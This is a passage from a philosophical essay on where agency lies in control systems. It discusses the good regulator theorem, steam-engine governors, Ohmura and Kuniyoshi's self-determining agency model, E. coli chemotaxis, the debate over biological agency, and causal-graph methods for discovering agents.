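The theorem itself is much weaker. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) first describes it as requiring effective controllers to model their environment internally, but then states it more carefully. Among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest must be "homomorphic images" of the system. Roughly, the behaviour of each is a simplified copy of the system's.

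Suppose a gardener heats a greenhouse, and wood and coal work equally well on cold days. Tossing a coin to choose between them keeps the temperature just as steady as always burning coal on those days, but it is needlessly complicated. If we remove this variation, the weather determines the fuel. A card listing coal for cold days, wood for mild days and nothing for hot days would then count as a model of the weather, because it gives one response for each state of the weather. It doesn't have to describe or predict the weather.

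So Conant and Ashby didn't prove what their title claims. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gardener who tosses a coin is a good regulator too, and the theorem doesn't apply to her. The proof also assumes that the regulator has complete information about the system, but nothing in Watt's governor detects how many looms the engine is driving. And because the standard is whether the outcome is predictable, not whether it is good, a gardener who killed the plants by keeping them at exactly 60° every day would be an excellent regulator.

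Virgo and colleagues prove another theorem, which covers every good regulator but uses a different idea of a model. Suppose a heater is either on or off, and the room is at 19° or 20°. When the heater is on at 19°, the room warms to 20°, and the sensor reading turns the heater off. The room then cools to 19°, and the new reading turns the heater on again. The combinations "on, 19°" and "off, 20°" therefore lead only to each other. If the owner wants the room to stay between 19° and 20°, the heater is a good regulator, because the system can stay forever within a set of states that all satisfy the owner.

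When the heater is on, an observer can now interpret it as believing that the room is at 19°, and when it is off, that the room is at 20°. These "beliefs" change exactly as a sensible person's would if she knew how the room worked and saw the same readings. They also always imply that the owner's goal is met.

According to the theorem, this is possible if and only if a system regulates successfully. The belief that goes with a given regulator state is a list of all the environment states that can occur with it in the set the system never leaves. Because the system never leaves this set, the list always includes the environment's actual state, and the updated list always includes its next state. The regulator doesn't need to observe its whole environment, and it can regulate its own internal state, as an animal regulates its body temperature. However, the proof covers only deterministic systems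 that change in discrete steps, so it doesn't directly apply to a continuously spinning governor.

A model in this sense can be trivial. A doorstop holds a door open just by being there. It has only one state, so the belief we attribute to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that the theorem applies to doorstops but say we needn't take the interpretation seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who rules out suspects as evidence comes in. Most of the systems that interest them lie between the two.

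The theorem also leaves the observer to decide where the regulator ends and its environment begins, what its goal is, and how it is supposed to achieve it. The definitions treat the two sides almost identically, so we could just as well say that the room regulates the heater. This makes the theorem a precise version of Dennett's intentional stance. Virgo and colleagues agree with Dennett that the regularities that allow such an interpretation really are in the system. But we can't use the theorem to tell whether something has a goal, because we have to supply the goal before we can apply the theorem.

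### Who sets the target speed?

For a steam engine, the obvious answer is the engineer. Maxwell's equations show how. Jenkin's governor has a normal speed of

V₁ + W/F

where V₁ is the lowest speed at which it acts, F is again the force per unit of excess speed, and W is a constant force from a weight. An engineer who wants the machine to run faster can hang a heavier weight. There is no dial with the desired speed written on it, and no part compares the actual speed with a number.

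Virgo and colleagues would say that the observer attributes the target to the machine. This seems right for Watt's governor, which settles at a different speed for each load, so no single speed stands out as the target. It is less convincing for Jenkin's, which returns to the same speed whatever the load. An observer could still treat Jenkin's governor as aiming at something else, such as not flying apart, but that would not explain why it returns to that particular speed. Weinberger notes that the difference in causal structure between the two governors matters for the debate about whether such targets belong to a system or we attribute them to it.

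Even if the target belongs to the machine, the machine didn't choose it. Suppose we add a device that changes the weight according to how much cloth the mill has to deliver. This device has a target too, the amount of cloth, so we could add a third device to set that, and so on. People seem to face the same regress. When a man reaches for a cup, something guides his hand towards it, and something else in him made the cup the target. If every controller needs another to set its target, we find only smaller and smaller men inside him, which philosophers call homunculi, and never reach the man himself.

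*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, by Yoshiyuki Ohmura, Earnest Kota Carr and Yasuo Kuniyoshi, describes the problem of finding where an action starts in the brain. We can trace a movement back from the muscles to the motor neurons and then to the motor cortex, but there is no clear point where we can say the action began. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi conclude that causes at a single level can never explain how an action starts.

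A simpler reply is that the regress stops at a controller whose target nobody has to set while it runs, just as nobody has to adjust Jenkin's weight while the machine is running. But then the target comes from whatever built the controller, whether an engineer or, for a person, evolution and upbringing, and Sapolsky would say he has argued this all along.

### A law that chooses the equation

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi want a system that sets its own targets. They describe it at two levels. The lower level consists of physical quantities, such as the states of neurons and the strengths of their connections. The higher level consists of the mathematical functions that networks of neurons compute. These functions supervene on the neurons.

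They have been developing the idea for some time. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2024), in *Mental causation in a physical world*, noted that the target in ordinary feedback control often comes from outside, as when people label the examples that a neural network learns from. They suggested using an equation between the system's own functions as the target instead. Their main example is

XY = YX

which says that applying Y and then X gives the same result as applying X and then Y. The difference between the two results is the error, and the system adjusts its connections to reduce it. They tested the idea by adding this kind of error to the training of an artificial neural network.

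For example, suppose X multiplies a number by a and Y adds k to it, with a = 2 and k = 3. Starting from 1, applying Y and then X gives 4 and then 8, while applying X and then Y gives 2 and then 5. The error is the difference between the two results, which is 3 here and k(a − 1) in general. The system can remove it by moving a to 1 or k to 0.

The target here is a relation between two of the system's own functions, so nobody has to supply a number from outside. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi think this is essential. A target such as a particular joint angle means nothing without a scale of measurement, and they argue that people set such scales by agreement, so a system can't determine one by itself.

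The 2024 paper left open how the system would choose the equation. The later model adds a second law to do this. Leaving out some variables, the two laws are

neurons at the next step = p(neurons now, error now)

sequence at the next step = P(sequence now)

The sequence lists which functions to combine and in what order, and so determines which equation the system has to satisfy. If the sequence changes from XY = YX to XX = X, the error in our example becomes 4 − 2 = 2, although a and k are still 2 and 3. The system now has to change a, and k no longer matters. So a change in the sequence alters the neurons indirectly, by changing the error, which leads feedback to alter the neurons.

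This is meant to solve the problem of intervening on a higher-level cause, such as a wish, separately from the neurons. In this model, we can change the sequence while leaving the neurons as they are, then see what happens to them.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi identify the law P with the "I". In their view, agent causation is this law changing the sequence based on experience, and event causation is the new sequence changing the neurons through feedback. When a man reaches for a cup, the "I" makes having the cup his goal, and the goal then moves his hand. If this is right, Chisholm and Davidson were describing two stages of one process.

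### Why the higher level needs its own law

They argue for the second law by proving a lemma about what happens without it. Suppose that the neurons change according to the law p, and that this law takes account of the function X:

neurons at the next step = p(neurons now, X)

This looks like a case of the higher level influencing the lower. But the neurons determine X, so wherever X appears in the law, we can replace it with a description of the neurons. The result is a new law that mentions only neurons:

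neurons at the next step = p′(neurons now)

We can leave X out and still describe everything that happens. The paper concludes that X is an epiphenomenon, which accompanies the physical process but has no effect on it, and that this would be true even if using X improved our predictions.

Feedback alone doesn't give the higher level an effect of its own. If the system's target is always XY = YX, the error is always k(a − 1), and we can calculate how a and k will change without mentioning X or Y. This substitution fails only if the equation changes in a way the neurons don't determine. The higher level therefore needs a law of its own to have any effect.

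The lemma is correct, but it proves less than the paper suggests. It shows that we can eliminate X from the law, which is also true of many things we call causes. We could replace the angle of Watt's arms with a description of all their atoms, but the angle would still make a difference to the valve. List and Menzies would say that X can be a cause if the neurons' behaviour depends on X and not on the details of how they compute it. Someone who accepts their view can resist Kim's argument that physical causes leave no causal role for mental ones, without needing a second law.

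### Where is the sequence stored?

The sequence must be somewhere. In a computer it would be in memory, and in a brain it would presumably be in some neurons. Suppose that our example stores its choice of equation in a switch q, which is 0 for XY = YX and 1 for XX = X. Starting from the number 1, the error is

(1 − q) × k(a − 1) + q × (a² − a)

One set of equations can now describe how a, k and q all change, without referring to levels. It contains everything in the two laws. The proof of the lemma uses the same kind of substitution, but here the lower level includes the switch.

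Ohmura and Kuniyoshi don't deny that we can do this. In *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory* (2026), they say that a neural mechanism plays the role of the "I", and that without the asymmetry between cause and effect their model would be indistinguishable from an ordinary single-level system. They don't conclude that the "I" is then just another component, but it seems to follow. The mechanism that operates the switch has causes and effects within the system, which is what we meant by a component.

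Ohmura and Kuniyoshi give their best reply in a later paper, *Causal Stance* (2026). They accept that extra physical parts do the selecting, and that physics can describe the whole model as one deterministic system, but they argue that such a description leaves out the direction of causation. If we flip the switch, a and k will change differently, but changing a or k by hand doesn't move the switch. They write such one-way relations with ":=" instead of "=". If we replace every ":=" with "=", we lose the information about what we could use to control what, just as we did by scrambling the equations for Pearl's circuit.

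On this view, the single law is true but incomplete. Physics can be deterministic even though, in the causal description, the lower-level neurons don't determine their own future, because the sequence also affects them. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say their dualism is a matter of description and isn't meant to settle what the mind ultimately is.

This is a good answer to anyone who says that the selecting mechanism does nothing. We could show that it makes a difference by intervening on it. But the direction of causation doesn't tell us which things are at a higher level. Suppose that a clerk hangs a heavier weight on Jenkin's governor every Monday and removes it every Friday. The clerk's timetable affects the machine, but not the other way round. We could write separate laws for the timetable and the machine, but this would be an ordinary case of one thing acting on another.

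The 2024 paper makes a similar distinction. It describes a program in read-only memory that controls a processor, and says that this is not a whole acting on its own parts, because the memory and the processor are physically different things. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi could correctly answer that their functions X and Y, unlike the program, consist of the neurons that the feedback changes. But according to their own lemma, X and Y would do nothing without the selecting mechanism, which has physical parts of its own.

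The influence is also unlikely to run only one way. The paper on dual process theory connects the two laws with fast and slow thinking. The fast process adjusts neurons to satisfy the current equations, and the slow process changes the equations when they can't all be satisfied. This is an attractive account of a man who wants coffee but also wants to follow his doctor's advice, since no movement of his arm will satisfy both wishes. But the slow process then has to respond to the error, which depends on the neurons. Otherwise the "I" could never notice that anything was wrong. So the neurons influence the "I" as well, and we can't separate the two levels by saying that causes run only from one to the other.

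The selecting law also has to come from somewhere. If its function is to reduce conflict between equations, it has a target that it didn't set. We could add another law to set that target, but this would start the regress again. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* concedes that it isn't yet fully clear how a system could determine "meaningful" goals internally.

Without some account of such goals, the model counts too many things as agents. A timer that switched between XY = YX and XX = X every hour would satisfy the equation for P, and each switch would change what the rest of the system did. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi distinguish four grades of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent determinism", in which the agent's own law determines what it does. The two equations don't exclude the timer from the highest grade, though it seems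 to reach the second at most.

If the "I" turns out to be a component, that is a problem for the claim that the agent has higher-level laws, but it doesn't show that there is no agent. A part of the brain that chose goals in response to what was happening could govern the rest of the brain and body as the arms of Watt's governor regulate the engine, and could do so far more flexibly. But that part wouldn't be the whole man, who also has the hand that reaches for the cup and the thirst that the coffee is meant to satisfy. A governor has nothing like the thirst, since it keeps turning even if the engine runs at the wrong speed and the weaver loses the cloth.

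## A swimming bacterium: is the whole organism the agent?

Unlike a steam-engine governor, a bacterium has to find food to keep itself intact. If it fails, it runs out of energy, and the parts that steer it break down along with the rest of the cell. Biologists know nearly every molecule in its steering system, so if one of them governs the cell, we should be able to find it.

The best-studied case is *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and is about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It swims with several corkscrew-shaped filaments called flagella, each with its own rotary motor. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line for about a second, which biologists call a run. When some of the motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second.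 Then it sets off in a new, largely random direction.

The cell can't aim at food, but it tumbles less often when conditions are improving. Suppose it swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and runs towards food last 1.5 seconds while runs away last 1 second. A run in each direction takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back, so it gains 5 micrometres per run on average. After 2,000 runs, which take about 42 minutes, it is a centimetre closer.

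To do this, the cell has to detect whether food is getting more concentrated. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland quickly mixed a related bacterium into a richer solution. The food was then equally concentrated everywhere, so there was no difference between the front and back of a cell to detect. The bacteria still swam smoothly for a while before they went back to tumbling as usual, which showed that they were responding to a change over time.

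### How the cell compares present with past

Food molecules bind to receptors in the cell's membrane. On the inside, the receptors control an enzyme called CheA. Active CheA puts phosphate groups on a small protein, CheY, which drifts through the cell to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. Food makes CheA less active, so the chain of effects is

more food → less active CheA → less CheY with phosphate → fewer tumbles

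With only this chain, a cell in a rich solution would hardly ever tumble, even while swimming away from the richest part. A slower process prevents this. An enzyme called CheR attaches chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. The tags make CheA more active, which offsets the effect of the food.

Tagging is slow, so the number of tags depends on how much food there was a little while ago, while the number of food molecules on the receptors depends on how much there is now. CheA's activity depends on both, so it changes when the current amount of food differs from the recent amount. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* traces this idea back to Macnab and Koshland, who proposed that a fast enzyme and a slow one act on the same signal in opposite directions.

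The bacterium responds to the proportional change in food concentration. According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, the size of the response follows the logarithm of the concentration, so going from 1 unit of food to 2 has about the same effect as going from 100 to 200. *E. coli* has an unusually simple system. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, note that most bacteria have several versions of these proteins and more complex pathways.

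### Why adaptation is exact

If the food stays at its new level, CheA's activity returns almost exactly to where it was before. This is surprising because cells differ in how much of each enzyme they contain, and we might expect a cell with too much CheR to overshoot.

In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler showed that exact adaptation doesn't require the right amounts. Suppose that CheR adds tags at a constant rate r, and that CheB removes them only from active receptors. If A is the share of receptors that are active, CheB removes tags at a rate bA, and

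rate of change in tags = r − bA

The number of tags stops changing only when A = r/b. The amount of food doesn't appear in this formula, so the activity has to return to the same value at any food level. For example, if r is 2 and b is 6, the resting activity is 1/3. If a burst of food lowers the activity to 1/6, CheR still adds 2 tags per unit of time, but CheB now removes only 1. Tags build up and raise the activity back towards 1/3. A cell with more CheR has a higher resting activity but returns to it just as exactly.

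Uri Alon, with Barkai, Leibler and others, confirmed this in 1999 by varying CheR in living cells from about half to fifty times the normal amount. The resting rate of tumbling changed a great deal, but adaptation stayed precise.

In 2000, Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues recognised the mechanism as one engineers already used. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* credits them with showing that perfect adaptation in chemotaxis results from integral feedback, in which the correction depends on the error added up over time. Here the tags add up the difference between the actual activity and r/b. Jenkin's governor works the same way, and neither it nor the cell has a part that records the target value.

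### Which molecule is in charge?

No single part of the steering system seems to be the agent on its own. CheY looks like a good candidate because it makes the motors reverse, and a cell without it never tumbles and can't steer. But CheY has no effect on the motors until CheA puts a phosphate on it, and CheA's activity depends on the receptors. The motors carry out the turn but have no contact with the food. CheR and CheB maintain the record of past conditions, but CheR adds tags at the same rate whatever is happening outside.

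The receptors are a better candidate, because they combine the effects of past and present food. But they work together. Hansen, Endres and Wingreen (2008), in *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli*, modelled a strongly connected cluster of receptors. Experiments indicate that CheR or CheB, while attached to one receptor, also acts on a neighbourhood of five to seven.

The whole feedback loop also seems a poor candidate for the agent, because it regulates the wrong thing. It keeps CheA's activity at r/b, and it would do this best if the cell stayed forever in unchanging water, even water with no food in it. Finding food requires a larger loop that runs outside the cell. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that each turn affects what the receptors meet next. The food then provides the energy and materials for making more receptors, enzymes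 and flagella, so everything involved in feeding includes most of the cell.

### Parts that maintain one another

In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for agency:

- **Individuality:** the system sets itself apart from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary.
- **Asymmetry of interaction:** the system and its surroundings affect each other, but the system itself regulates some of the exchange.
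- **Normativity:** what the system does can succeed or fail by norms of its own.

*E. coli* plausibly meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, changes what it encounters by swimming, and starves if it swims the wrong way for long enough. A speck of dust in the same water also moves, but only because water molecules knock into it, so it fails the asymmetry condition. A patient's hand tremor comes from their own body but doesn't succeed or fail at anything. Watt's governor can fail, but only by the engineer's norms.

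Fulda reports in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that Barandiaran and colleagues don't think we can define agency by behaviour alone. They want to know what kind of organisation could produce these features by itself. The organisational account, which Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio set out in a 2015 book, gives an answer.

The account starts from constraints, which are structures that channel a process without being used up in it. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged, and a membrane keeps molecules together. But enzymes and membranes wear out, so the cell has to replace them. Its enzymes make the materials for the membrane, the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting away, and proteins in the membrane let in the food the cell needs to make more enzymes. Moreno and Mossio call this closure of constraints. Each constraint depends on others in the cell, and together they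 maintain the whole set.

For Moreno and Mossio, an agent is a system of this kind in which some of the constraints regulate exchanges with the environment. The flagella do this by moving the cell to food, which helps maintain the whole cell, including the flagella. The agent's goal is to keep the whole organisation going, and nobody has to set it from outside, because a cell that didn't keep itself going wouldn't exist.

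This is a better answer to the regress of target-setters than adding another law or controller. However, it makes survival the standard for everything. Fulda objects that an animal can fail to catch an insect, or fail to lower its temperature slightly, without dying. The males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, are an even harder case for the account. They mate so frantically that they develop anaemia and internal bleeding, and they die soon after the breeding season. Males that researchers kept away from females lived longer. If an animal's goal is to maintain itself, these males are failing badly. Moreno and Mossio could say that the organisation continues in the offspring, but then the individual animal no longer seems to be the agent with that goal.

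### Eight criteria for a cause that is a whole

Closure explains why the parts belong together, but it doesn't show that the whole causes anything. Potter and Mitchell try to show this without the mystery that surrounds agent causation in the philosophy of action. In their view, an organism would not be needed to explain its own behaviour if everything it does were determined by its environment, by some part inside it, or by its smallest physical constituents. Their eight criteria are meant to rule out all three possibilities. The last column applies the criteria to *E. coli*.

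| Criterion | What it requires | In *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A boundary, and work to stay out of equilibrium with the surroundings | Its membrane lets receptors pass on a signal without letting the chemical in |
| Persistence | An organisation that outlasts its material | The cell keeps replacing its molecules |
| Endogenous activity | Activity that doesn't need an outside trigger | It runs and tumbles even in uniform water |
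| Holistic integration | Parts whose effects depend on the rest | The state of its metabolism alters how it steers |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Physics that leaves the next state open | Quantum events leave the future of its molecules open |
| Multiple realisability | Many detailed states with the same effect | It doesn't matter which CheY molecules reach a motor |
| Historicity | A past that explains why signals have the effects they do | Its ancestors did better when they swam towards food |
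| Agent-level normativity | Things that are good or bad for the whole | Food keeps the whole cell alive |

Potter and Mitchell use chemotaxis to argue that no single part of a bacterium is responsible for its behavior. Biologists arrive at a neat chain from receptor to motor by holding the rest of the cell constant. In normal life, the cell's metabolism continually affects the chain, and the cell also responds to acidity, temperature and salt. In one experiment, the system that responds to heat shock altered respiration.

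This is good evidence against treating the pathway as self-contained. But it shows only that more parts matter than we thought, and we could add the metabolic parts to the chain without mentioning the whole organism.

The argument from history is more ambitious and relies on Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Food triggers a longer run, but for Potter and Mitchell the structuring cause is that swimming towards food helped the cell's ancestors survive. They conclude that signals in an organism have their effects because of what they mean to it. I think this confuses why such cells exist, which history explains, with how a signal has its effect now. If chance assembled an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell, with no ancestors, the copy would swim up a food gradient just as well, so history adds nothing to the signal's present effect.

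Potter and Mitchell don't claim that the organism adds a force of its own. When they discuss animals with minds, they say that causation by beliefs, desires and intentions, taken together and in light of the animal's history, "just is agent causation". A follower of Chisholm would call this event causation under another name. Potter and Mitchell could answer that an intention can't exist without someone who has it. That is true, but a dent can't exist without a dented object either, so this dependence doesn't distinguish intentions from other states.

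### Does a lost bacterium have more agency?

Babcock and McShea also locate agency inside the organism. They think a goal-directed thing always gets its direction from something larger that surrounds it, which they call a field. Gravity directs a falling rock, and a food gradient directs a bacterium such as *E. coli*. A system is an agent to the extent that the fields directing it are inside it, where larger structures direct smaller ones.

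They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one out to sea, while the other wants to get away from noisy children. Both move in a particular direction, but only the second does so because of fields inside the swimmer, namely the brain states that make up wanting peace and quiet.

A bacterium therefore has more agency outside a food gradient than in one, because nothing external is directing it. A dung beetle normally uses polarised light from the sky to roll its ball straight away from the dung pile. With a shield over its head it gets lost, and Babcock and McShea say that it, too, then has more control over its movement. They accept this consequence. In their view, agency isn't always good for an organism, and a bacterium with complete agency would starve. They expect that Moreno and Mossio, by contrast, wouldn't call the bacterium's aimless swimming agency,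 since it doesn't help to maintain the cell.

This seems to confuse control with independence. Babcock and McShea say that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up in B, and by that definition the food does control the bacterium. But Watt's governor wouldn't control its engine any better if we disconnected it from the spindle. A beetle that can see the sky has more control over where it ends up, and that is presumably the kind of control that matters to it. The account also implies that hurricanes have some agency, since their rotation directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it. Anyone who thinks an agent needs something at stake will see this as a reason to prefer the organisational account.

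### The case against biological agency

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) argue that biologists should stop looking for agents in bacteria. They criticize the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determined activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. Their main example of this claim is a 2022 paper by Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh. They call biological agency a concept "without a research program" and dispute each part of it.

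They start by arguing that, for organisms without complex minds, being goal-directed just means being adapted. *E. coli* swims towards food because cells that did so left more descendants. If we try to identify goals without natural selection, we can't tell which attributions are right. For example, if a stem cell fails to develop into a specialised cell and dies, we can't tell whether dying was its goal. Defining a goal as a state the system reliably reaches from many starting points would make death a goal of all animals, and staying close to the ground a goal of most of them.

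Next, they deny that a whole affecting its parts is a special kind of explanation. Ion channels change the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, and the voltage opens and closes the channels. The cell thus influences its own proteins, and biologists study this influence by ordinary experiments. Nobody says the voltage has agency. If a cell behaves differently in different surroundings, we should include the surroundings in the mechanism.

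Their best argument is that we can't test whether the whole cell or its parts caused a particular tumble. We can remove CheY, warm the cell or make the water more acidic and see what happens, but each of these changes a part or a property. To change the cell as a whole, we would have to destroy, move or squash it, and that wouldn't tell us which had caused the tumble.

DiFrisco and Gawne treat choice in a similar way. *E. coli* can switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose, and some biologists call this a decision. DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to say that the cell has several stable states and that conditions move it from one to another, as also happens in some chemical mixtures and heated liquids. They suggest that the language of decisions comes from our habit of seeing minds everywhere. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving,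 and most viewers described the shapes as chasing or helping one another.

Finally, they ask what agency would add to the study of wound healing, for example. Saying the body has the goal of healing doesn't tell us which signals to measure, or why some wounds fail to heal. They also reject the reply that bacteria have a little agency and humans have a lot. The dinosaurs that birds evolved from didn't fly a little, and saying they did wouldn't explain how flight evolved.

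### What defenders say

Ball argues in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that the paper he is answering makes a category error. He agrees that some writers have made extravagant claims, but he thinks of agency as something to explain, not as a rival explanation. Photosynthesis consists entirely of light absorption, electron transfers and other molecular events, yet nobody wants to drop the word. Knowing that hunger is adaptive doesn't tell us how it works. Natural selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not why a particular fox gave up a chase halfway across a field. A theory of agency would explain how animals combine information about terrain, tiredness and danger to decide what to do.

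This fairly answers the charge that agency must be mystical. But it gives up the claim that agency explains behaviour, and biologists can identify a photosynthesising leaf much more easily than an agent. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), which is sympathetic to the idea, says that a proper theory of agency doesn't yet exist. It also reports Sultan's reply that DiFrisco and Gawne misunderstood her proposal, and that it involves nothing "spooky" and makes the existence of agency a testable hypothesis. The philosopher Samir Okasha suspects that agency is often just a fancy word for the ability to respond differently to different conditions.

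Other defenders have tried to supply tests. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, imagine removing something and putting it back at a random place in its normal environment. A free-living cell or a whole hive of honey bees would carry on, but a gene or a kidney would fail to maintain itself unless someone reconnected it in the right place. By this test, *E. coli* is a candidate for having goals, but no molecule in its steering system is.

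Autonomous retrotransposons also pass, which is one of the less comfortable results. These are stretches of DNA that contain the instructions for copying themselves to new places in the genome. Bourrat and Barron say only that whatever passes is a candidate. They also say that talk of goals can save time but may hide important details.

*A Matter of Time* accepts DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint that "agency" is often a label for behaviour that nobody yet understands. It proposes reserving the word for systems that maintain themselves and also adjust how they interact with their environment in anticipation of what may happen. It also offers a provisional list of signs of agency. *E. coli* would be a borderline case. It extends a run when conditions have recently improved, as though the improvement will continue, but this may be too simple to count as anticipation.

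Defenders of agency don't agree with one another about development either. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) argues for agent causation but finds little evidence for the literal claim that developing organisms purposively control their own development. That claim is close to the one DiFrisco and Gawne attack in Sultan's work.

### Fulda's two demands

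Fulda doesn't discuss DiFrisco and Gawne, and he assumes two things they dispute, that agency needn't involve a mind and that goals are a separate matter from natural selection. But he argues that a good account of agency must locate it among physical causes and show that we can't explain what agents do without appealing to agency.

He thinks the organisational account meets the first demand but not the second. Once we have described how the cell's constraints maintain one another, the word "agent" seems to add nothing. Walsh's ecological account does the reverse. It explains an organism's behaviour by its goals, the responses available to it, and the opportunities and obstacles around it, but it doesn't explain how the organism works inside.

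Fulda uses the example of *E. coli* swimming up a glucose gradient to show why goals are indispensable. The signaling pathway from receptor to motor explains how the cell produced this particular route. But under different conditions the cell would have taken another route to the glucose, and Fulda says that if this pathway had failed, the cell would have used an alternative. All these routes are ways to get food, so we need the goal to explain the pattern.

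He combines the two accounts by comparing agency to viscosity. Honey and milk are made of different molecules, but both resist flowing, and we define viscosity by that resistance. Similarly, we could define agency by a pattern of behaviour and then use the organisational account to explain how cells produce that pattern.

A bacterium is a poor example of a system that finds another way to its goal when one is blocked. If we remove the protein CheY, the cell has no other way to steer and just swims on. In the 1960s Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, because they fit its receptors. If we knew only that the cell was seeking food, we would expect it to ignore them. We can predict both behaviours correctly from the mechanism, and integral feedback explains why the cell copes so well with changes in the amounts of its enzymes.

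Fulda could say that these are failures, and that only something with a goal can fail. That is a good reason to keep the word "goal", since we couldn't tell from a list of molecular events that anything had gone wrong. DiFrisco and Gawne would reply that natural selection already supplies the standard for failure, because the receptors evolved to find food. So Fulda's second demand remains unmet for *E. coli*, though it may be easier to meet for animals that do try something else when their first method fails.

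### Did the whole bacterium do it?

Saying that the whole bacterium swam to the food means at least that no single part did. That is literally true, because CheY never goes anywhere without the cell and gets no benefit from the food by itself. If we follow DiFrisco and Gawne's advice and keep adding to the mechanism whatever affects the steering, we end up with something very close to the whole cell. DiFrisco and Gawne are then describing the same causes as Potter and Mitchell.

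Taken this way, the claim avoids the dilemma's second premise, that whatever makes a difference to a system is either a component of it or outside it. The cell is neither one of its own components nor outside itself. We can also draw the boundary around a drop of water that contains the cell and its food. The cell is then a component, but it regulates its own position in the drop, as a governor regulates an engine. Unlike the governor, the cell keeps itself in existence by doing this.

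But people sometimes also mean that the whole acts on its parts and contributes something that the organised parts together do not. Nothing in chemotaxis supports this, and accepting it would bring back the dilemma, because we would have to ask where this further contribution came from.

Watson proposes a way for a whole to be more of an agent than its parts without any such addition. The proposal is to measure how well a system solves problems that put its parts in conflict, especially when this requires a short-term loss for a later gain. The ability belongs to the system if it comes from relationships among the parts that changed through experience. The behaviour still depends entirely on the parts and their current organisation. *E. coli* would probably score low. Its tags keep a brief record of the past, but it doesn't learn to avoid a chemical it can't eat, however often it swims up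 to it.

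## An actor–critic program and voting countries: finding the agent in a causal graph

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A mouse, for example, would soon stop running to a corner where it never found food, but *E. coli* cannot adapt in this way.

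A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become harder to please. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't be any bigger if the pipe were wider.

If Kenton and colleagues are right, something that nothing could move wouldn't be an agent, because it couldn't adapt. This reverses the dilemma's third premise, that being moved by its causes keeps a component from governing anything.

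### A mouse on ice

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and heads left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and slides the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

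If it heads left, its chance is only 0.3, so it should head right.

We can draw this as a causal network with three variables:

direction → position → cheese

The drawing would be the same for a clockwork mouse that always headed right. To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism variable, which determines how that variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism variable for the position is how icy the floor is, the one for the cheese is where the cheese usually lies, and the one for the direction is the mouse's rule for choosing.

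Now we can experiment on the mechanisms. If we put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, a real mouse will learn to head left. If we leave the cheese on the right but make the floor so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four, a well-informed mouse will head left in order to slide right. The clockwork mouse heads right every time. So the real mouse's network has two extra arrows:

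iciness → mouse's rule

usual place of the cheese → mouse's rule

These arrows run the opposite way to the ordinary ones, because what the mouse does depends on what its actions lead to. Nothing travels backwards in time, since the mouse runs the course many times and what it finds on the early runs affects what it does later. If we leave the early runs out of the drawing, their influence appears as a direct arrow from the cheese's usual place to the mouse's rule. Because the mouse learns from earlier runs, the experiment needs lasting changes. If we moved the cheese once without warning, the mouse would head the usual way and probably miss it.

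The method can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. Suppose we make the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up. It then has no reason to take account of the ice, so the arrow from the iciness disappears. This shows that the mouse's position was only a means to something else. The arrow from the cheese can't disappear in this way, because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model for us to remove. It disappears only if we stop the mouse's direction from affecting its position. Kenton and colleagues take such an arrow to run from a goal to a decision.

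They prove that such experiments identify every goal and decision correctly, given some strong assumptions. Every agent must always choose the best option and break ties in a fixed order, so Ralph couldn't pick New York on one occasion and Mayberry on another. Real mice and people don't meet this standard, so experiments on them provide evidence, not proof.

### Does a thermostat pass?

If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on in cold weather, making the room colder. So a thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. Watt's governor would fail in the same way if we reversed the linkage to its valve. When the engine sped up, the valve would open further, and the governor would not correct this.

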